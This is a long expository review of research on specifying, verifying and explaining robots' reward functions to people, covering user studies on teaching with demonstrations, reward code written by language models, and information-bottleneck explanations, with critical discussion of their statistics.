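In theory, if the reward is a weighted sum and she can state every feature's exact contribution, one answer is enough, because it effectively gives the weights. If she only compares explanations, each comparison should rule out about half of the remaining possibilities, so seven would remove 99%. But that estimate assumes that the explanations point in random directions, which Mahmud and colleagues say may not hold in practice. Their experiments used 64 comparisons for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

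The results depended heavily on the type of explanation. Some explanations gave each feature's contribution with a plus or minus sign, while others were saliency maps, which show how strongly a feature matters but not in which direction. In the dog example, the tester could learn from a saliency map that dogs matter, but not whether the function rewarded stopping for them or driving on. In the simulated version of the task, a perfect reward function lost 2.0 points on average. Signed explanations got the loss down to 2.01, while saliency maps left it at 15.6. A method that used no explanations lost 4.2, so an explanation that leaves out the sign can be worse than none.

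Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five simulated domains, where it usually came close to the best possible result. But they report no human participants, and the method relies on accurate feedback. A real tester might misread a list of contributions, or approve one because she has the same blind spot as the drivers. She also needs features she can understand. Even if she makes no mistakes, she approves only the reward function, and the policy the robot learns from it may still behave differently.

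### Robots that name the feature they are unsure about

Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot identify the feature it has learned least about, so a tester doesn't have to know where to look. Their method relies on people being generally consistent about what they attend to. If a cup stays upright in every demonstration but its distance from the laptop varies widely, the person probably neglected that distance. The algorithm compares the variation in each feature with the variation in simulated demonstrations, where the features that mattered are known. The robot then says that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

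The researchers tested the request on 12 people who guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. All of them knew the robot should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics. Each participant worked under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed the movement it had learned so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. To isolate the effect of the request, the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature.

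| Request | Average change in reward recovery |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Robot names the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Reward recovery measures how well the robot's preferred movements score on the true reward function, scaled so that the difference between the worst and best available movements is 1. Naming the feature was the only request that helped (p < 0.001 against each of the others), but the gain was small, about 2% of that range.

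Most of that gain came from how the algorithm used the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the algorithm gave the new demonstrations more weight on that feature and less on the others. Without this adjustment, recovery fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The request is still useful because the adjustment is justified only when there is information about what the person was attending to. But the study provides only weak evidence that people gave much better demonstrations.

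Participants did not find the named request significantly less demanding. Five preferred it, five preferred to see the robot's behaviour, and two preferred no guidance. However, those who watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had got wrong. As with the delivery robot in the lobby, seeing what a robot does may not reveal which of its priorities caused the behaviour.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, replaces the extra demonstrations with easier questions. The robot shows the person two movements and asks which one they prefer. Before choosing its questions, the algorithm keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards its estimates for neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then picks pairs of movements that differ on the neglected features.

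Another 12 people answered questions about a simulated arm with a coffee cup. Each tried all four combinations of corrected or uncorrected starting beliefs and questions that did or did not name the neglected feature. After ten questions per task, correcting the beliefs and naming the feature had each improved reward recovery (p < 0.001 for each), and doing both helped more than doing either alone. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and it reduced the workload. But participants did not feel significantly better able to tell the robot what it needed to learn, and they did not significantly prefer any condition.

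In this study too, the researchers told the system which features were neglected, so people did not encounter a wrong diagnosis. In simulations, where the algorithm had to identify the neglected features itself, the corrected beliefs improved recovery by 13.0% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. When the algorithm mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded good information and had to ask more questions to recover it.

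Naming one feature at a time also teaches the robot little about trade-offs between features. In simulations where people attended only to the named feature, recovery sometimes rose at first and then fell as they answered more questions. Their answers showed which way the robot should treat the laptop, but not how much the laptop should matter relative to keeping the cup upright. One participant in the user study also said they weren't sure how much to prioritise the feature over the others. To learn such trade-offs, the robot eventually has to ask about several features together.

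*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) deals with situations missing from the data. Its algorithm picks several reward functions that could still be right, then invents scenes where they would lead to different behaviour, for instance by changing a path from grass to gravel. It shows people the resulting routes and asks which they prefer. The same approach could simulate a dog on the road without its owner, and a wrong answer in the simulator would do no harm.

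### Reward functions written by language models

Developers can also ask a large language model to write the reward function as code. In Eureka (Ma et al., 2023), GPT-4 writes several candidate functions, simulated robots train on them, and GPT-4 uses the results to write better ones. REvolve (Hazra et al., 2025) also has people compare videos of the resulting behaviour and uses their choices to decide which functions to keep.

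Such code is easier to inspect than a neural network that outputs a score, because an engineer can read which quantities it measures and notice which are missing. If the function for the car in the dog example leaves out animals, she can find that out quickly by reading it. With a neural network, she would have to test many scenes and might not think to include one with an animal.

However, a developer who can read a reward function may still be unable to predict what it will make a robot do. More than half of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study got four numbers wrong, even though they had chosen the numbers themselves. An engineer reading code that a model wrote has not gone through the reasoning behind it, and the names in the code may mislead her. A term labelled "pedestrian safety" might count only people directly in front of the car. She would still need to calculate the total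 score for a crash, for a parked car and for a successful trip, as Knox and colleagues do, but she can easily automate that calculation.

Systems like Eureka also automate trial and error. They keep the functions that produced the best results in training, so they may favour functions that suit one learning algorithm, as the experts did. So a robot's good performance is little evidence that anyone can read its priorities from the code.

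A language model can play a smaller role, which leaves the developer less to inspect. In one simulation, Merker and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a description of the coffee task and asked which of eight features a typical person would consider necessary. It answered 1 or 0 for each, and the algorithm then learned the weights from demonstrations. A developer can check eight yes-or-no answers much faster than a page of code, and anyone who knows that hot coffee can damage a laptop can help. But she still has to find out what the weights are and what they lead the robot to do.

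## Teaching users what a robot values through examples

Developers who understand a robot's reward function still have to convey it to users. One way is to show users examples of the robot's behaviour that reveal its priorities. Ordinary use may provide few such examples, since a self-driving car on an empty road drives the same way under many different reward functions.

People choose their examples when they teach each other. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues compared people teaching a task by demonstration with people simply doing it. The teachers changed their behaviour in ways that fitted a Bayesian model of teaching, and even a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned better from their demonstrations. Robotics researchers have since had robots give the demonstrations and people infer the reward function.

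### How an algorithm chooses what to show

Huang and colleagues wrote an algorithm that chooses driving scenes for this purpose. It keeps a model of what the learner believes, in the form of a list of candidate weights with a probability for each. At the start every candidate is equally likely, which is the model's prior. Each time the learner watches the car, the algorithm updates the model with Bayes' rule:

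P(θ | ξ₁, ξ₂, …) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × P(ξ₂ | θ) × …

Here θ is a candidate set of weights and ξ₁ is the first trajectory she sees. P(ξ₁ | θ) is how plausible she would find that trajectory if the car had those weights.

The algorithm is given the true weights, so it can compute how the car would drive in every available scene and how much seeing each drive would raise the learner's belief in those weights. It shows her the scene that would raise her belief most, updates its model of her beliefs and searches again. It stops after ten scenes, or earlier if no other scene would help.

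For example, the direct route for the delivery robot in the lobby takes 20 seconds, 5 of them close to people, and the robot loses w points for each of those 5 seconds. The true value of w is 4, but suppose a learner gives a probability of 0.2 to each of the values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| Scene | What the robot does | Values of w that fit | Belief in w = 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lobby | Goes direct | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.20 |
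| People, 55-second detour | Goes direct | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0.25 |
| People, 45-second detour | Goes direct | 0, 2, 4 | 0.33 |
| People, 35-second detour | Takes the detour | 4, 6, 8 | 0.33 |

The algorithm would start with the 35-second or the 45-second detour, because each rules out two values of w. It would then show the other, which leaves only w = 4.

Greedy selection picks the best next scene without planning the whole sequence. It can miss the best combination, but checking every set of ten from 21,216 scenes would take far too long. Huang and colleagues point out that greedy selection is provably close to the best possible for a learner who simply crosses candidates off a list. A scene rules out the same candidates whenever the learner sees it, so saving it for later never makes it more useful.

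### Allowing for learners who miss small differences

All of this depends on how the learner judges whether a trajectory fits a candidate set of weights. Under exact inference, P(ξ | θ) is 1 if no other trajectory scores higher under the weights θ, and 0 otherwise. This is reasonable in the lobby, where the robot has only two routes. But on the road, nearly every set of weights produces a slightly different drive. When Huang and colleagues ran their algorithm for an exact learner, it chose one scene and stopped, because that scene eliminated every wrong candidate.

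Since real passengers miss such small differences, the researchers measured the distance d between the trajectory she saw and the one that each candidate would have produced. They tried two ways of turning that distance into an update:

- **Threshold:** P(ξ | θ) ∝ 1 if d is at most τ, and 0 otherwise.
- **Gradual:** P(ξ | θ) ∝ e^(−λd), so a candidate becomes less likely as the distance grows but never disappears.

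Suppose three wrong candidates would have produced drives that differed from the one she saw by an average of 0.1, 0.5 and 6 metres. An exact learner rejects all three. With a threshold of 1 metre, she rejects only the third. With the gradual update and λ = 1 per metre, she multiplies their probabilities by 0.90, 0.61 and 0.002 respectively, so the first two remain quite plausible.

Huang and colleagues tried three measures of distance: the physical distance between the two trajectories, the difference in their rewards under the candidate's weights, and whether they followed the same broad strategy, such as merging in front. They combined each measure with both updates, but the two updates are equivalent for strategies, so this made five models of an approximate learner.

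The researchers set τ and λ to the values that made the algorithm show the most scenes, provided that those scenes still raised the modeled learner's belief in the true weights by at least 0.1. They did not measure how finely people distinguish one drive from another, so the models are educated guesses about human learners.

### What people learned from the driving scenes

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 161 who correctly named the car's two possible goals at the end. Each participant watched scenes selected for one of the five approximate learners or for the exact one. They then saw six new scenes and, in each, picked which of four possible trajectories best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, gaining that many points if they were right and losing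 that many if they were wrong.

The most successful model used physical distance and a threshold. Participants taught using this model scored significantly higher than those taught as if they were exact learners (p = 0.025). But most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference, and the researchers singled out the best one after seeing the scores. The best of five groups often looks good partly by luck, and a strict correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01.

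The number of scenes had a correlation of only 0.03 with performance, so showing more scenes did not by itself help people predict the car.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether chosen scenes taught people better than random ones. They recruited another 33 people, kept 28 and showed them eight random scenes, as if they had ridden in the car for a while. To avoid an unusually good or bad set, the researchers generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how informative they were and used the one in the middle. People taught with the best approximate model did better than this group, but not significantly (p = 0.23). Those who saw the single scene meant for an exact learner seemed to do worse than the random group.

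### Why one-sided examples can mislead

The researchers then looked at which test scenes people got wrong. In each situation where the other car mattered, the self-driving car had two possible strategies. For example, it could merge in front of a car or behind it, and it could follow a car ahead or change lanes to pass it. Participants tended to do well on strategies they had already seen. But those who had seen only one of the two strategies for a situation did worse on the other than people who had seen neither. People who had only seen the car merge in front, for instance, tended to think it always would.

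To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the helpful examples for each test scene, and gave a negative count when people had seen only the opposite strategy. The count correlated with people's scores at 0.83. They devised the count after noticing the pattern, so this correlation probably overstates how well it would predict new results.

They changed the algorithm to cover every strategy. It chooses scenes as before until another would barely raise the learner's belief in the true weights, then adds the most informative scenes it can find for the strategies the learner has not seen. They tested this on 63 new recruits, of whom they kept 53. To check whether coverage was enough without a model of the learner, they showed some recruits random scenes that also covered every strategy.

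| How the algorithm chose scenes | Result compared with ordinary random scenes |
|---|---|
| Best approximate model | Not significantly better (p = 0.23) |
| Random scenes covering every strategy | Not significantly better (p = 0.159) |
| Best approximate model, covering every strategy | Better (p = 0.049) |

The last result is the main evidence that teaching with selected examples works better than simply watching the car, but it only just reaches the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for testing several hypotheses. With three comparisons, a strict correction would lower the threshold to about 0.017. The paper also reports a marginal overall benefit from coverage (p = 0.07), but its reported statistic, F(1,107) = 1.82, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18.

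The finding about one-sided examples suggests that companies can mislead people even with genuine videos of their robots. If a manufacturer releases ten clips of its car merging behind other traffic, viewers could become worse at predicting when the car will cut in than people who have seen no videos. A fair set of demonstrations would show the car giving way in some scenes and going first in others, with enough detail for viewers to see what made the difference.

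### Whether people infer rewards or copy examples

Someone inferring reward weights should not conclude from one merge that the car always merges in front. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may instead learn the robot's policy directly, by remembering what it did and expecting the same in similar situations. This is called imitation learning, and it requires examples that resemble the situations the learner will face, whereas someone inferring rewards benefits most from seeing close decisions.

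Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested whether people infer an agent's rewards or imitate its choices. They showed 147 participants examples of a software agent's choices and asked them to predict nine more. Half the examples suited a learner who infers rewards and half suited an imitator, and each participant saw only one kind. Some participants watched an agent move around a grid of coloured squares. Others saw one choose treatments for simulated HIV patients based on six blood measurements, with the names of the disease and drugs disguised.

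In the medical task, 78% of participants described some form of imitation, such as looking for the most similar patient, and only one person described inferring rewards. Participants who saw the imitator's examples predicted 45% of choices correctly, compared with 33% for those who saw the other kind (p < 0.001). Guessing would have been correct 25% of the time.

On the grid, 27% of participants described inferring rewards and 15% described imitation, while the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The kind of example made no significant difference there (38% against 37%). But participants who described inferring rewards were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. As in Narayan's study, participants chose their own way of reasoning, so this gap may partly reflect ability.

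Lage and colleagues suspect that people imitate more when a task is unfamiliar. Someone who doesn't know how a drug changes a patient's blood cannot plan a treatment, even if she knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Most passengers know roughly how traffic works, so they may find it easier to reason about a car's priorities than a surgical robot's.

Examples that are ideal in theory can also be too hard to understand. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) showed 54 people two or three demonstrations per task. The group that saw the demonstrations that narrowed the possible weights the most later predicted 61% of routes correctly, compared with 65% and 67% for the groups that saw less informative ones. These differences were not significant, but people rated demonstrations as less informative when they contained more information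 in theory.

In a second experiment with 108 people, the researchers varied how the demonstrations looked. Some participants saw uncluttered scenes in which little changed from one demonstration to the next, so the cause of a new route stood out. They solved 45% of the hard tests, while those who saw cluttered and dissimilar scenes solved 31%. Layout may therefore matter as much as content. Even so, no group averaged more than 50% on the hard tests.

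### Examples that differ from what the learner expects

A demonstration teaches little if the learner already expected it. Lee and colleagues built their 2022 method on this idea. For example, when their mud-avoiding robot drives through the larger mud patch, the demonstration is informative because the learner expects a detour. The detour is a counterfactual, a route the robot could have taken but did not.

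The algorithm samples from the reward functions the learner might still believe the robot has. For each sampled function, it works out which route she would expect the robot to take in every possible scene. It compares these routes with the robot's real ones and shows her the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of the remaining reward functions. It then draws a new sample from those that are left and repeats.

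The standard method creates its counterfactuals by changing one step of the robot's route and assuming that the robot behaves optimally afterwards. This is easy to compute, but it can produce routes that nobody would expect, such as one that starts around the mud and then turns back through it. No reward function in the task would favour such a route, so a person learns nothing from ruling it out.

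In the user study, 216 people learned about robots in three small grid tasks, where abstract shapes represented mud and other objects. Participants watched five or seven demonstrations per task, then drew the route they expected in six new layouts. The researchers excluded four participants as outliers.

| How the algorithm chose demonstrations | Easy tests correct | Hard tests correct |
|---|---|---|
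| One-step changes to the robot's route | 90% | 37% |
| Routes the learner would expect | 83% | 44% |

Modelling the learner's expectations made people worse on easy tests (p = 0.002) and better on hard ones (p = 0.048), with no significant difference overall. It also took them more mental effort, and they replayed the demonstrations more often. Both methods narrowed the possible weights to the same final range, so an ideal learner would have learned the same from either.

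Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too surprising to follow. The method also assumed that each participant had understood all the earlier demonstrations. Someone who misunderstood the first detour would have gone on to the next demonstration with the wrong expectation, and the algorithm could not have detected this.

### Teaching with tests and feedback

The same researchers added tests in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024). Their system breaks the reward function into short lessons, such as how much the robot dislikes mud compared with taking extra steps. Each lesson works as follows:

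1. The learner watches one or more demonstrations.
2. She predicts the robot's route in a new scene.
3. If she is wrong, the system shows her the right answer beside her own, then gives her another demonstration and another test aimed at that mistake.
4. If she is wrong again, she gets more tests with feedback until she answers correctly. The next lesson then begins.

To pick suitable demonstrations, the system uses a particle filter to keep an up-to-date estimate of what she believes. The filter represents uncertainty with a large collection of guesses, or particles, each of which is one set of weights she might have in mind. After each demonstration or answer, the system gives more importance to particles that fit it and less to those that don't. From time to time it replaces unlikely particles with new ones near the likely ones, so it doesn't waste computation on beliefs she probably doesn't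 hold.

A particle filter can recover when a learner's answer contradicts the system's assumption about what she has learned. Suppose she sees the lobby robot take a 35-second detour around people, which implies that w is at least 3. In a test with a 30-second detour, she predicts that the robot will go straight through the crowd, as if w were at most 2. No value fits both, so a system that permanently rules out values would have none left. The particle filter only lowered the probability of values below 3, and by less for values close to 3. It can therefore raise those probabilities again, estimate that she probably didn't understand what the detour implied, and select another example. If her answers conflict too strongly with its estimate, it resets the particles.

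*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) proposes another method that selects demonstrations based on what the user currently believes about the reward.

Lee and colleagues scored people's predictions by regret, which is how much reward the robot would lose by taking the predicted route instead of its best one. When the lobby robot with w = 4 faces a 60-second detour, it goes direct and scores −40. Someone who predicts the detour, which scores −60, has a regret of 20. If the detour takes 42 seconds, the same mistake has a regret of 2. A wrong prediction therefore counts for less when the two routes have similar scores, whereas marking predictions right or wrong would count both mistakes equally.

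The researchers recruited 206 people and analysed 68 in each of three groups. Everyone learned about a delivery task and a harder task in which a robot could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving.

| Teaching method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and feedback | 0.29 |
| Demonstrations, tests, feedback and extra help after mistakes | 0.24 |

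The full system cut regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). Because the median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group, the improvement probably did not come from giving people more material. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from the tests and how much from the extra help.

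Most of the improvement came from the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. People already predicted well in the delivery task. The researchers scale the weights so that each step in that task lowers the reward by about 0.21. If they scored answers on the same scale, the average regret of 0.18 was less than the penalty for one wasted step.

People taught with the full system did not rate their understanding significantly higher than the others did (p = 0.41), even though they predicted the robot's behavior better. A developer who only asks users whether they understand a robot could therefore miss a real improvement. In the skateboard task, people who got tests without extra help found the teaching less usable than those who only watched demonstrations. Some of them wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion, and being told you are wrong without further help may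 be frustrating.

### Learning from wrong examples

Teachers sometimes ask pupils to find and correct the mistake in a worked solution. Studies in mathematics classrooms suggest that this helps pupils remember the material, even when it does not improve their immediate test scores. Narayan tried the same approach with robots in a thesis dated May 2025 and put online in August 2026.

The study used the delivery and skateboard tasks. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations, and only the practice tests differed between groups. The 14 people in the control group predicted the robot's route. Another 13 also explained their prediction in writing, which is called self-explanation. The remaining 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, then gave the right one and explained that too. After each mistake, participants in every group saw the correct route.

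Narayan based the wrong routes on mistakes people had made in the closed-loop study. If most wrong answers to a question were the same, Narayan used that answer as the example. Otherwise, Narayan looked for a misconception that could explain most of them. One common mistake was to send the robot through mud because the participant thought the penalty for crossing it was smaller than the penalty for two extra steps.

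Participants took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 of them returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second one. The data supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses about how the wrong examples would affect people's scores, retention, sense of understanding and mental effort.

| Measure | p-value for differences between the groups |
|---|---|
| Correct answers, immediate test | 0.528 |
| Correct answers, delayed test | 0.873 |
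| Regret, immediate test | 0.695 |
| Regret, delayed test | 0.927 |
| Change in correct answers between tests | 0.590 |
| Change in regret between tests | 0.234 |
| Ratings of improved understanding | 0.252 |
| Ratings of mental effort | 0.352 |

On average, the two groups that wrote explanations got more answers right in the delayed test than in the immediate one, while the control group got fewer right. Narayan writes in the abstract that this suggests both techniques improve retention, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The self-explanation group, whose regret fell the most, also lost 5 of its 13 members before the delayed test, and those who came back may have been the more motivated ones.

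The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. Some participants also wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, so they may not have done the thinking the technique is supposed to encourage.

The explanations did show how people reasoned. Of the 25 participants who wrote them, 15 mostly talked about the costs and benefits of different squares, and only 2 mostly referred to earlier examples. This supports the assumption behind most of these teaching methods, but Narayan had set up the task in terms of costs and benefits. Lee and colleagues warned in 2021 that telling people about rewards and features beforehand may encourage them to think that way.

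### What would change outside the laboratory

The tasks in these experiments were much simpler than a real robot's job. The car in Huang and colleagues' study shared a three-lane road with one other vehicle, and the robots in Narayan's study moved on grids of 12 and 30 squares. The algorithms search through the possible scenes for good examples, which becomes harder as the number of scenes and features grows. People may struggle sooner than the algorithms, since many could not solve the hard tests even when there were only three features.

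In the grid studies by Lee and colleagues and by Narayan, participants knew beforehand which features could matter. A new owner without this knowledge could learn the wrong reward function from demonstrations, unless the system tested her and recognised the mistake. Even testing her might not be enough, because a particle filter that contains only weights for the known features cannot represent a belief about some other feature, such as the belief that the robot is avoiding sunlight.

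The demonstrations also showed only robots that found the best route under their reward function, so people couldn't learn how often a robot would fail. A clip of a car failing to detect a cyclist may lead viewers to conclude that its reward function gives no weight to cyclists' safety. But if the company leaves out such clips, viewers may overestimate the car's competence even as they learn its priorities correctly.

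Most of the studies tested people right after teaching them, and the longest delay, in Narayan's study, was about a day, so we can tell little from them about what a user would remember after a month. A software update could also change the weights, and users would then have to learn them again.

Finally, users have to be willing to complete the training. In the closed-loop study, the median participant needed 11 demonstrations and tests for the delivery robot task and 22 for the skateboard task. That may be acceptable for a warehouse worker who will spend years beside the same machines, but few people would do it before a ten-minute taxi ride, and pedestrians would have no opportunity to do it.

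People who teach a robot may need less separate training, because they see what it has learned through their own questions and corrections. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes robots that ask their teacher to choose between two movements. If both movements pick up a chair leg but carry it to different places, the teacher can tell that the robot has learned how to grasp the leg but not where to put it. For people who don't teach the robot, Huang and colleagues suggest combining demonstrations with pictures of the reward function or explanations in words, which might take less time.

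## Describing the reward function to users directly

A developer can also tell users what the robot's reward function contains. For the delivery robot in the lobby, the developer could say in one sentence that w, the penalty for each second the robot spends close to people, is 4.

Most robots have longer reward functions, and users may not be able to take in a complete description. Researchers have therefore tried several ways to present the information. The table shows what each might look like for the lobby robot, whose direct route takes 20 seconds, 5 of them close to people.

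| Method | What the user might read |
|---|---|
| List of features and weights | Each second of travel costs 1 point, and each second close to people costs another 4 |
| Grouped features | Crossing staff areas costs little, and crossing public areas costs a lot |
| Predicted reward in labelled parts | Direct route: time −20, people −20. Detour: time −35, people 0 |
| Correction of a misunderstanding | The robot does not always avoid people. It crosses the lobby if the detour would add more than 20 seconds |

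### Lists of features and weights

A list of weights is complete, but a user can easily misread it if she ignores the units. The lobby robot's weights are −1 per second of travel and −4 per second close to people, so closeness seems to matter more. If the developer measures travel in minutes instead, its weight becomes −60 and travel time seems to matter far more, though the robot behaves as before. An exchange rate avoids this problem, because the robot will accept up to four seconds of delay to avoid one second close to people whichever units the developer chose.

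Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of reward explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When the reward function had more features, people understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Direct information about the reward worked well for both simple and complex functions, but giving people all or nearly all of that information also raised their workload. In complex settings, abstractions, which replace detailed features with broader groups, supported understanding better than any method except direct information. They also came with a lower workload and better ratings.

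Workload here means the mental effort a task demands compared with how much the person can give. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, success and frustration.

In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) reports further experiments that varied how many tasks people did at once and how many robots shared the job. Together, the experiments again suggested a trade-off between giving people complete information and limiting their workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but they had to suit the task, situation and user. People also rated scenarios with more robots more favourably, so several robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to understand than a few with complicated ones.

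A worker might manage a list of ten reward weights in a training session but find it distracting on the warehouse floor. Studies of AI in general disagree about whether explanations raise workload, lower it or make little difference. Laboratory conditions may hide any extra workload. When Merker and colleagues had a robot arm name the feature it was unsure about, participants reported a low workload in every condition, perhaps because nobody was hurrying them.

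Even experts can fail to predict what behavior a list of weights will produce. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose reward functions that would improve an agent's policy. When they saw only the functions, 55% did no better than random choice. Some complained that they had to rely on intuition and that comparing functions was slow and tedious.

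The researchers then added a score for how closely each function's ranking of trajectories agreed with a human stakeholder's. Average workload was 1.96 with the score and 3.19 without it (p = 0.003). Only about 11 people seem to have taken part, judging by the percentages in the paper. Still, the result fits what Booth and colleagues found when experts designed reward functions of four numbers.

### Measuring whether someone has understood

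To compare explanations, researchers need to measure how closely a person's idea of the reward function matches the robot's actual one. Sanneman's thesis proposes four measures and tests them on people. A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, produced two components, feature alignment and policy alignment. Feature alignment is how closely the person's features and weights match the robot's. Policy alignment is how closely the behaviour implied by the person's version of the reward matches the behaviour implied by the robot's.

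Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use one measure of each kind. For feature alignment, they ask people to rank the features by importance, then break the ranking into pairs:

feature ranking = (pairs in both rankings) / (pairs in either ranking)

Suppose a robot's reward function ranks closeness to people first, travel time second and battery use third. This gives three pairs: closeness above time, closeness above battery, and time above battery. A user who swaps the last two features gets the first two pairs right but puts battery above time. The two rankings contain four distinct pairs in total and share two of them, so she scores 2/4, or 0.5.

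For policy alignment, people draw the route they think is best under the reward function. The researchers score that route, R(person), against the best and worst possible ones:

best demonstration = 1 − (R(best) − R(person)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

This converts the regret that Lee and colleagues used into a score from 0 to 1. Suppose the lobby robot's worst possible trip in the time allowed scores −100 and its best scores −40, a range of 60. A user who wrongly picks the 60-second detour, which has a regret of 20, gets 1 − 20/60, or 0.67.

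People can do well on the feature measures and badly on the policy measures, or the reverse. A user who thinks w is 6 when it is 4 would still correctly choose the 35-second detour. Another might rank all the features correctly but draw a poor route, because she also has to work out the best behaviour. Sanneman and Shah's factor analysis found weaker links between the policy measures and their component than between the feature measures and theirs. Sanneman and colleagues think this extra step is the likely reason.

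Neither measure shows whether the user approves of the robot's priorities. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) addresses that question, and defines a robot as exactly aligned with a person if the robot's policy is optimal under that person's reward function. A user could understand a robot perfectly and find that it fails this test. The user's understanding and the robot's alignment can also change after researchers measure them. A 2025 review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reports that researchers still know little about how to assess alignment while people and machines continue to interact.

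### Grouping features with the information bottleneck

A developer who groups features by hand has to guess which details the user can do without. Sanneman and colleagues let an algorithm make that choice, using a method called the information bottleneck. It involves three quantities: X is the original features, Y is the reward and Z is the group into which the explanation puts each case. The algorithm looks for the grouping that maximises:

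I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

- **I(Y; Z)** is informativeness, the number of bits that the group reveals about the reward. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.
- **I(X; Z)** is complexity, the number of bits about the original features that the grouping keeps.
- **β** is the price of complexity. A higher β produces fewer and broader groups.

The researchers prefer to judge an explanation by a fourth quantity, distortion. They calculate it by guessing the reward in each case from its group alone, then averaging the squared errors. The best guess is the group's average reward.

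An invented example shows how these quantities differ. Suppose a delivery robot loses points depending on which of eight areas of a building it crosses, and it has to consider each area equally often. It loses 0 points for the loading bay, 1 each for the store room and the back corridor, 2 for the staff car park, 7 for the lobby, 8 each for the café and the waiting room, and 9 for the playroom. The loading bay, car park, lobby and playroom are on the ground floor, and the rest are upstairs.

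| Explanation | Complexity | Informativeness | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every area costs about 4.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 12.75 |
| Staff areas cost about 1, public areas about 8 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Both floors cost about 4.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 12.75 |
| One group for each different cost | 2.5 bits | 2.5 bits | 0 |
| All eight areas listed separately | 3 bits | 2.5 bits | 0 |

Dividing the building into staff and public areas removes 96% of the distortion, while dividing it by floor removes none, though each division takes one bit. Both have the same informativeness, because knowing that an area is on the ground floor rules out costs of 1 and 8. But this doesn't help a user predict whether the robot will avoid the area, since the cost could still be as low as 0 or as high as 9. Distortion distinguishes the two divisions because it accounts for the size of the errors.

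The best number of groups depends on how much effort the user can spare. Suppose the developer scores each explanation by adding its distortion to its number of bits multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 1, the staff-and-public explanation has the lowest total in the table, at 1.5. With a weight of 0.1, its total is 0.6, and the explanation with a group for each cost does better, at 0.25. The staff-and-public explanation might suit a visitor, and the more detailed one might suit someone who plans the robot's routes.

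### Testing the groupings on people

Sanneman and colleagues tested this approach in two domains. In the first, participants saw heat maps of 25-square grids and drew a route that collected as much reward as possible. In one, the Manhattan grid, the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square, while in the other each square had a random reward. In the second domain, participants collected coloured samples whose value depended on how much blue they contained. The value either rose smoothly with the amount of blue or jumped between eight levels.

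To vary distortion without changing complexity, the researchers made some groupings that ignored the true reward, like the division by floor in the example above. For instance, they divided the grid into vertical strips or sorted the colours by how red they were. Each reward function had 15 possible explanations, and each participant saw one explanation for each of the two functions in a domain. The researchers analysed responses from 45 people per domain, after excluding those that were incomplete or careless.

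The table shows how strongly each pair of quantities moved together, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Reward function | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Smooth colours | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Stepped colours | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

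Correlations reported without a p-value were significant at p < 0.001. For every reward function, people ranked the features less accurately as distortion rose. The link between complexity and workload was significant only on the random grid, but it became significant in both domains when the researchers combined each domain's two reward functions and allowed for some people reporting more effort than others. In the combined model for the grids, the workload score rises from about 80 with no information to 147 with two bits.

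These correlations show that more faithful explanations helped, but people may still have understood the reward poorly. In the model for the grids, an explanation with no distortion leads to a feature-ranking score of only 0.35 out of 1, compared with 0.33 for someone who orders half of the pairs correctly and half incorrectly.

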